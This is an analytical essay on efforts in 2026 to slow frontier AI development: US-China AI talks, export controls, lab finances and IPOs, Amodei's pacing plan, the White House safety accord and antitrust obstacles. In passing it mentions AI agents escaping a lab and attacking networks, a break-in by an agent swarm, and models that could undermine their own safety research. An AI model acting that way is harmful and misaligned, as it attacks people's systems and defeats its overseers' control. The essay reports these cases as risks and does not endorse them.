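Much of what Chinese companies do fits the second aim. Almost all of their models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander say the companies chose openness to embed the models widely in technology at home and abroad. Qi quotes the bank JPMorgan, which found that the United States still led in capability after a run of Chinese releases in the summer of 2026, while China was "competing aggressively on cost, openness and distribution".

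But the same releases also came close to the American frontier. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, reports that China's investment in AI was set to grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion, compared with $110 billion of private investment in the United States, though the two totals may not cover the same things. Xi has also said clearly that he wants China to lead the world in AI. Beijing seems to want both leadership and wide use, though its companies compete most visibly for wide use. American officials, who see capable models arriving every few months, have little reason to assume that wide use is all China wants.

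One American complaint about China weakens Bessent's argument. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Officials have also accused Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If these accusations are true, Chinese labs are advancing faster partly because of American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them too. It would probably not stop them, since Chinese researchers also do plenty of original work, but the United States would lose less of its lead than the phrase "the Chinese won't pause" implies.

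### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the May summit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. The agreement set no limit on what either country could build.

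Officials held the first dialogue in September, within a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders' summit followed a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published afterwards, and the two texts contain the same commitments:

- a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next round due in November;
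- a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

The two governments used different names for their AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue".

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and Reuters reported that major differences over AI remained. Neither government announced limits on training, rules for releasing models or a right to inspect the other's labs.

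An incident channel is still worth having. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese networks, officials in Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick, honest warning could stop them from retaliating. The channel would do little to sustain a slowdown, though, because a country that speeds up in secret has no incident to report until something goes wrong.

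Bessent wants each side to be able to use the channel to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

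The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little definite. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records no agreement on guardrails but reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as planned. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

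### Do export controls help or hurt?

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls with a rule that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. American controls already limited sales of advanced AI chips to China. The new rule covers data centres elsewhere that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). It also requires a licence to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, to stop Chinese customers from using them over the internet, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

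Supporters of restraint have a reason to favor such controls, because a wider American lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard may race on while the leader pauses, so a wider lead could increase American restraint while reducing Chinese restraint. The controls also support the view in Chinese state media that "safety" is another word for containment.

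The United States could instead bargain with its export controls, offering chips in return for Chinese limits on dangerous models. Beijing wants to head off new controls, according to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. With access to chips, China would lose less by coming second, which would make mutual restraint easier to sustain. But if the deal collapsed, those chips would help China race.

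MacCarthy and Schonander reject such a trade and want export controls kept out of the safety talks altogether. They point out that even Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants much tighter controls, thinks the two countries can cooperate on safety at the same time. Separating the two issues is probably the best way to keep the talks alive as long as they cover testing methods and incident reports. But the two governments could hardly agree on a slowdown without discussing computing power, which largely determines how fast a lab can train models.

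According to CNN, the U.S. administration is split over chip sales, and Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier in November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), Ng quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who thinks both sides may start with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust.

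### Will it take a crisis?

Chatham House thinks serious, lasting cooperation may have to wait for a crisis in which "the political costs of inaction clearly exceed the costs of coordination". It argues that the United States has no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it wished, and that China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training methods. International bodies can't force either country to cooperate, and regulators everywhere lack the money and staff to judge what private labs are doing. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, less than the big labs spend in a week. Governments also disagree about basic facts, including how dangerous the systems are.

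Chatham House's argument is weakest on American incentives. Washington can regulate OpenAI but not a Chinese lab, so if a dangerous model could do harm from anywhere, the United States has something to gain from a treaty. The point about China is stronger, and any inspection plan has to address it.

The opposing view is that shared danger already gives both governments enough reason to negotiate, even if they don't trust each other. The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that a rogue AI causing chaos in China would threaten its rule. The party probably thinks it has its own labs under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors, so it would want to know what Washington is doing to prevent that. The think tank's proposals for the September summit included an incident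 line, an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing and open publication of alignment research. The summit produced the incident line and a date for more talks, but no commitment to discuss pacing.

Publishing alignment research is unusual in that the United States could gain from it even if China published nothing in return. Chinese labs that used the research would build safer models, and Americans would face less danger from them. If the United States slowed down alone, it would have no similar guarantee of benefiting.

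MacCarthy and Schonander favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country takes precautions for its own reasons and tells the other about them. They cite the 2024 statement by Xi and then-President Biden that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither leader made his policy conditional on the other's. Because neither country promises anything in exchange, this approach avoids the problem of cheating, but it also means each country will take only the precautions it would take anyway. Those are unlikely to include a slowdown that would cause one side to lose its lead.

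Events in 2026 give each view some support. MacCarthy and Schonander say the turning point for the talks was Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had found serious flaws in widely used software. That demonstration of danger influenced both governments before any catastrophe occurred. The Hugging Face break-in in July was more alarming, and within about two months Trump and Xi had agreed on an incident channel. But neither event has so far persuaded them to limit AI development, and it may take a much larger shock to do so.

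Waiting for a larger shock would be a poor plan, since the shock might be too large to recover from. A crisis might also make cooperation harder, because a country attacked by its rival's AI may not believe the attack was an accident. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing should make a habit of talking before their first AI crisis.

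### What can other countries do?

No other country can slow the development of the most advanced AI by restraining its own companies, because almost all of the leading labs are American or Chinese. Many governments are also reluctant to try. Chatham House finds that middle powers are less keen on strict rules because they worry about losing access to the best models, and that the European Union has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness. The United Nations works by consensus, so its texts tend to include only what the least willing member will accept.

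Some smaller countries have more influence than this suggests because they host data centres. The new American chip rule names five of them because Chinese companies could rent computing power there. An agreement that limited computing power only in the United States and China would still let companies rent it elsewhere, so Malaysia and Singapore would have to be part of any such deal.

Britain is seeking a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

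The G20 is a sensible place to try, since the United States and China are both members. Both have already endorsed human control in some form and agreed to tell each other about incidents, so those parts of the compact would add little. Independent checks will be harder, given what Chatham House reports about China's secrecy. Trump is also an obstacle. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Britain might get both governments to sign by leaving the checks vague, but the compact's four subjects do not include how fast anyone builds the next model.

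## How does money push AI companies to keep going?

Frontier AI labs have their own financial reasons to keep training new models, which neither Washington nor Beijing orders them to do. One is the cost of computing power. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a lab has to reserve computing power long before it knows how much AI its customers will want. It then owes the money even if the customers don't appear, and it can pay only from sales or investors' money. Customers may leave if a rival's model is clearly better, and investors have paid a price for their stakes that makes sense only if sales keep growing. A lab that slows down alone therefore puts both sources of money at risk.

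### Bills that fall due years ahead

Four companies do much of the building. Amazon plans about $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Their combined total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

The four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to Bloomberg figures in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations bring in less cash than they spend on new buildings and equipment. Oracle also has negative free cash flow but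 keeps building because it expects OpenAI and other labs to keep renting from it, according to a Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026).

Alphabet and Meta can fall back on advertising, but Anthropic has no second business. It has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with some contracts running to 2045. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at the same rate, so its sales have to grow a good deal just to cover these commitments.

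Anthropic has committed to pay billions for compute, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of the company's contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that missing certain payments could also put it in default on other agreements.

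Many suppliers also have a financial stake in the labs. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers it loans to pay for the equipment, and in November bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google, Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft bought shares in the same private sale. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio. If either lab slowed down, its suppliers could lose money as sellers, lenders and shareholders at once. Zinner adds that suppliers have contractual rights over Anthropic's financing, but that this doesn't show anyone has used those rights to pressure the company.

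### Can a lab afford to fall behind?

Anthropic fell slightly behind in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's public share-offering document, reports that customers disliked several of Anthropic's new models and that OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz calls poor growth by the company's own standards, though he mentions claims that the season was partly to blame. A year-long pause would be a much harder test of whether a company can withstand falling behind, and no frontier lab has tried one.

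Anthropic's accounts are also healthier than its headline loss of about $80 billion suggests. That loss came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares, and the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the share sale at $131 billion, and Zinner reports that the sale added about $117 billion. Together, these sums would cover the computing bills due in the next year three and a half times. Anthropic could survive several months of restraint, even if it lost some customers, but it could not stop growing for years without renegotiating its contracts or raising much more capital. OpenAI probably has less room to slow down, since 虎嗅网's commentary describes it as making huge losses and steadily using up cash.

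Investors allow less time than the contracts do. They valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it priced its IPO, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. By September, the commentary reports, expectations for 2028 revenue had reached $190–200 billion, about four times the annual rate in May. A company with such a valuation can disappoint its shareholders even if it is growing quickly.

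### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic warns buyers of its shares that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 filing cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company says that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research. If those models misbehaved, they could undermine the work meant to control them. The company also doubts that the insurance industry could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

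Companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, so these warnings are weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's leaders are. The passages on strategy are more informative, because investors will expect the company to follow it. Anthropic writes that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and admits that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic plans to have AI build better AI, and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Mowshowitz thinks that in the document Anthropic plays down both the danger and how much it would have to give up for safety.

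### Could shareholders stop a slowdown?

If Anthropic's leaders decided to slow down, shareholders would find it hard to vote them out. The company is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance profit, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

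Two further arrangements protect the leadership. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on the other three directors and on most other matters, and public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares normally carry no vote. Anthropic designed the founders' share partly to insulate them from outside shareholder pressure, according to two people quoted in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

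The protection is weakest when the founders disagree. If most of them can't agree how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A costly slowdown could well split them. The trust could still keep a majority of directors who supported restraint, but Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Outsiders can't check all the trust's powers because its governing agreement is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

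Nothing in the structure requires restraint either. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz expects them to provide ordinary good governance rather than police AI safety. They could in principle replace a reckless board or one they thought too cautious.

Shareholders who can't vote can still sell their shares, and a falling price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduce the value of employees' shares. The founders would lose money too. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and would keep about $4 billion after giving away the 80% that each has pledged. Their control of the company lets them accept such a loss, which the head of an ordinary listed company often can't do for long.

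### How the markets took the September calls

Amodei published his call for pacing on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk soon backed it. On Monday, the next American trading day, Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). In Tokyo, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

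The companies that buy the chips did better. Alphabet was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, though Amazon fell, according to *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell.

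The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost only 0.48% that day. Oil prices and borrowing costs were also rising, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Those pressures may explain some of the general fall, but not easily why chipmakers fell while several of their biggest customers rose. The prices also reflect how likely investors thought a slowdown was, and Luria doubted that it was real because no lab had announced a halt to training. A binding agreement might have moved prices much further.

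Altman had meanwhile said that OpenAI would delay its public share sale from 2026 to 2027, citing safety and alignment work as an important reason. 虎嗅网's commentary suggests another motive, since a listed OpenAI would have to explain its losses and spending commitments to the public markets much more often. The two reasons are compatible. The delay spares OpenAI from justifying safety decisions to new shareholders every quarter, but it doesn't delay any model, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

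Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale, and Amodei's essay did not deter buyers. They bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Trading had opened the day before at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The shares closed at $88.91 on the second day. Investors will evidently pay for a company whose chief executive wants the industry to slow down together. It remains unknown whether they would pay as much for a company that slowed down alone, because Anthropic had told them it would not do so.

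### Why governments want the boom to last

A government that slowed AI would also put part of its economy at risk. Martin cites a projection that AI investment in 2027 could reach 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces). Axios estimated in the summer that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to hopes for AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth was in those same shares.

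The effect on growth so far is smaller. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The investment is huge, but most of the money goes on imports, such as chips made in Taiwan, which add nothing to American production. Including the effect of the stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large".

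These figures measure what the boom has added so far, so they don't show what a sudden end to it would cost. A crash in share prices could do more damage than the earlier rise did good. The figures also leave out any future productivity gains, which are much of what investors are paying for. Still, an American government that fears a slowdown has more reason to worry about people's savings than about losing current growth.

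Some of the political pressure works against AI companies. Data centres need land, water and a lot of electricity, and in the 2026 midterm campaign the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked the Republican senator Jon Husted over data centres' effect on household bills. Politicians could respond by making companies pay for new power stations or by allowing fewer data centres to be built. Neither would necessarily slow the improvement of models, though a shortage of computing power might.

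### When a slowdown would pay

Money doesn't always favour speed. Suppose that two labs share a market worth $4 billion a month, and that each new model costs $10 billion to develop. Each lab releases a model in January and can release a better one in July. If their models are equally good, they split the market. If only one lab has the July model, it takes every customer for the rest of the year. These invented figures give the following yearly profits, the first lab's before the second's:

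| | Second lab releases one model | Second lab releases two models |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab releases one model** | $14bn / $14bn | $2bn / $16bn |
| **First lab releases two models** | $16bn / $2bn | $4bn / $4bn |

This is a prisoner's dilemma even though neither lab cares about safety. Each earns more by releasing the second model whatever its rival does, so both release it and make $4 billion each. If they could agree to skip it, each would make $14 billion. 虎嗅网's commentary makes the same argument about the real labs. Longer gaps between releases would give existing models more time to earn money and delay the next big round of spending, but no lab dares to stop first.

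The example leaves out two things that make a joint slowdown less attractive. First, better models may bring in new customers. With these figures, both labs would rather race if the July models raised the market from $4 billion to more than about $7.3 billion a month. Second, a lab that has already promised to pay for computing saves nothing by leaving it idle. If that were true of the whole $10 billion, the gain from a joint slowdown would disappear unless the lab used the spare computing to serve more customers. Anthropic may be able to do so, since it says it has underestimated its computing needs before.

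Critics of the September calls think the leaders had found a way to profit from caution. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI official, called their proposal "a regulatory capture", an attempt to make regulation serve the companies it should restrain. Outside audits and safety tests cost a large lab relatively little but could keep a small one out of the market. In Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, said such rules would in practice "slow competitors more than the leaders themselves". Another Chinese analyst, Zhang Xiaorong, thought the calls could help Anthropic's share sale by letting the company present weaker growth as responsible leadership.

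The critics are right that the leading companies could profit from a slowdown, but that depends on who else slows down. If only OpenAI and Anthropic did, the technology analyst Dan Ives expected Meta and others to use the time to catch up. Musk's xAI, which is behind them, would welcome the chance. Customers could also turn to Chinese models, which already account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. Leading companies that wanted to protect their profits would therefore want a slowdown that also bound their rivals at home and in China. Companies that sincerely feared a race would want the same, so the scope of Amodei's proposal doesn't show his motives. A selfish motive wouldn't make a slowdown less safe, and it might make the companies more likely to stick to it. But it would give competition authorities a reason to ask whether customers were paying more for older models.

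Slowing deployment is much harder to reconcile with profit than slowing training. A lab that postpones training can postpone some of the cost, but one that withholds a finished model has already spent the money and gives up the sales. Anthropic takes in about $5.6 billion a month at its third-quarter rate. It lost far less than that when it withdrew Fable 5 in June, because customers could still use its older models, but a longer withdrawal would give them time to move to a competitor. Labs also lose sales when a company decides to use less AI and keep its staff, so they have no financial reason to want their customers to hold back, even when they have one to want slower training.

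## What happened when AI companies asked to slow down?

In the second half of 2026, people at the AI labs with the most to gain from moving fast asked for development to slow down. Their requests are a test of whether rivalry and money prevent restraint even among people who want it. If they do, we would expect the labs to commit readily to measures that barely weaken their position against rivals, make all other commitments conditional on what those rivals do, and keep building in the meantime.

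### The July letter

On 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement a few sentences long. More than 1,100 people signed it on the first day, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing it deliberately.

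The AI companies had not yet asked any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause, only the option to slow down later with a third party's support.

Anthropic endorsed the letter, which Amodei and several of his co-founders had signed. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that AI might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it, and that it hoped to contribute to American-led work on the tools. According to Axios, Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

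Support varied between labs. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a first-evening count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind lab (1.9%). These percentages probably understate support among the people who build the models, because the staff totals come from LinkedIn and cover every kind of job. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. SpaceX, which owns Musk's lab xAI, was conspicuously absent.

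Some people who fear AI thought the letter was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be disastrous, complained that it opened with AI's potential to create "a dramatically better future". He said experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, it would close immediately. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is soft but thinks a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important signatures.

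The labs' employees had asked government to prepare the way for a slowdown. In early September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which politicians instead asked the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" among themselves, with third parties to check it. They wanted the labs to start immediately because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

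### Amodei's three steps

The July signatories wanted the option of slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, Amodei argued that the time to use it had come, because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier lab should act as if the break-in had been its own. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

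1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

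Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Evaluators let other people see how a lab is behaving, which is useful in a coordination game, but they don't slow the lab down and they take away little of its lead. The limits on progress could set Anthropic back a great deal, and those depend on other companies and governments. Amodei is open about this, and presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

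Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems take over the building of their successors, and govern the pace of the frontier more generally. Amodei also explained why he wants Anthropic to stay near the front, an idea he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such messages.

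Amodei says that this influence is strongest when Anthropic leads, and admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. His theory gives a lab a safety reason not to slow down alone, on top of the commercial one. It may be true, since companies do copy each other to attract talent. But a company that wanted to win for reasons other than safety could use it to justify almost any lead.

### Who agreed?

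Altman and Musk backed the essay within days. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the call was "gaining traction" by the Monday. Hassabis had said in January that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios reported his warning in the week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

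Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had objected to Amodei's approach long before the essay. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that developers make a technology safe by working in the open, where others can examine it, and that people should not have to trust a few companies working out of sight. Huang has a financial interest in the question, since Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown. His point about secrecy is still fair, and embedded evaluators partly address it. But openness also has a drawback, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have downloaded it.

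### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among the executives at the White House that day, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

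Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection for frontier models: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. The accord is "morally binding", so nobody can sue a company for breaking it, but it leaves room for later federal legislation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

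Trump's AI task force set the deadlines on 3 December. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards they should audit against are settled.

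None of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord was a partial success for Amodei's plan. It extended a version of outside checking from Anthropic to its main American rivals within three weeks, but it left out the limits that the checking was meant to support.

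The leading labs' promises then stood as follows:

| | Promised whatever rivals do | Left to depend on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Embedded evaluators; stopping if it comes to believe that AI can't be built safely | Limits on how fast models improve |
| **OpenAI** | Pausing development at a "critical" level of risk until it has better controls | A slower pace for the whole field, if the world comes to need one |
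| **Google DeepMind** | The accord's safety team and auditor, through Google | A pause, which Hassabis favoured if every competitor joined |

OpenAI's promise is the most demanding, because it could halt the company's work even if its rivals carried on. But OpenAI decides when the promise applies. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed the critical threshold, and in late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, Nolan reported. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It has since rated GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for their hacking ability, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. OpenAI released both models, so it evidently considers its controls good enough.

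### A way out if a rival moves first

AI labs use safety frameworks to set out which dangers they will test for and how they will respond. In 2025, the frameworks of all three leading labs allowed them to take account of less careful rivals.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's framework of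 February 2025, the loosest of the three, the lab's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

Anthropic has since revised its policy, and the version in force since July 2026 adds a threshold for progress that AI itself has accelerated. The condition about rivals still applies to its plans for the pace of development. Its share-offering document showed that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

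A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if anybody can already use a rival's unprotected model to write a computer virus, protecting a second model of the same ability prevents little extra harm. But this argument applies to every lab except the first to weaken its safeguards, so one careless company can release all the others from their promises. The argument is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse, because a second lab that trains a model it can't control adds another chance of disaster, however reckless the first lab was.

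The clauses work like the threat of retaliation in a repeated game. If a lab knows its rivals will relax their safeguards when it does, it has some reason to stay careful. But a lab may misread what a rival has done, or describe it unfairly to excuse a decision it wanted to make anyway. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment is valuable because it lets rivals and the public dispute the excuse.

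### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Competition law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step. He calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, also named competition law among the difficulties.

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly suspicious of agreements to limit output. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release better models for six months, their customers could argue that the two had conspired to sell them older products at high prices. Customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses.

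Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that it could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself was harmful, and that the society should take that argument to Congress. Labs that say a race for better AI is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

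Any company may still legally slow down on its own. Rivals may jointly ask the government for a law, as they did in July and September, because the courts protect such petitions. They can usually develop safety standards together if they don't use the standards as cover for fixing prices or shutting out competitors. If a law limits the pace of development, companies can obey it without any private agreement. A private promise to match each other's pace is legally risky, though it is what labs in a coordination game need most.

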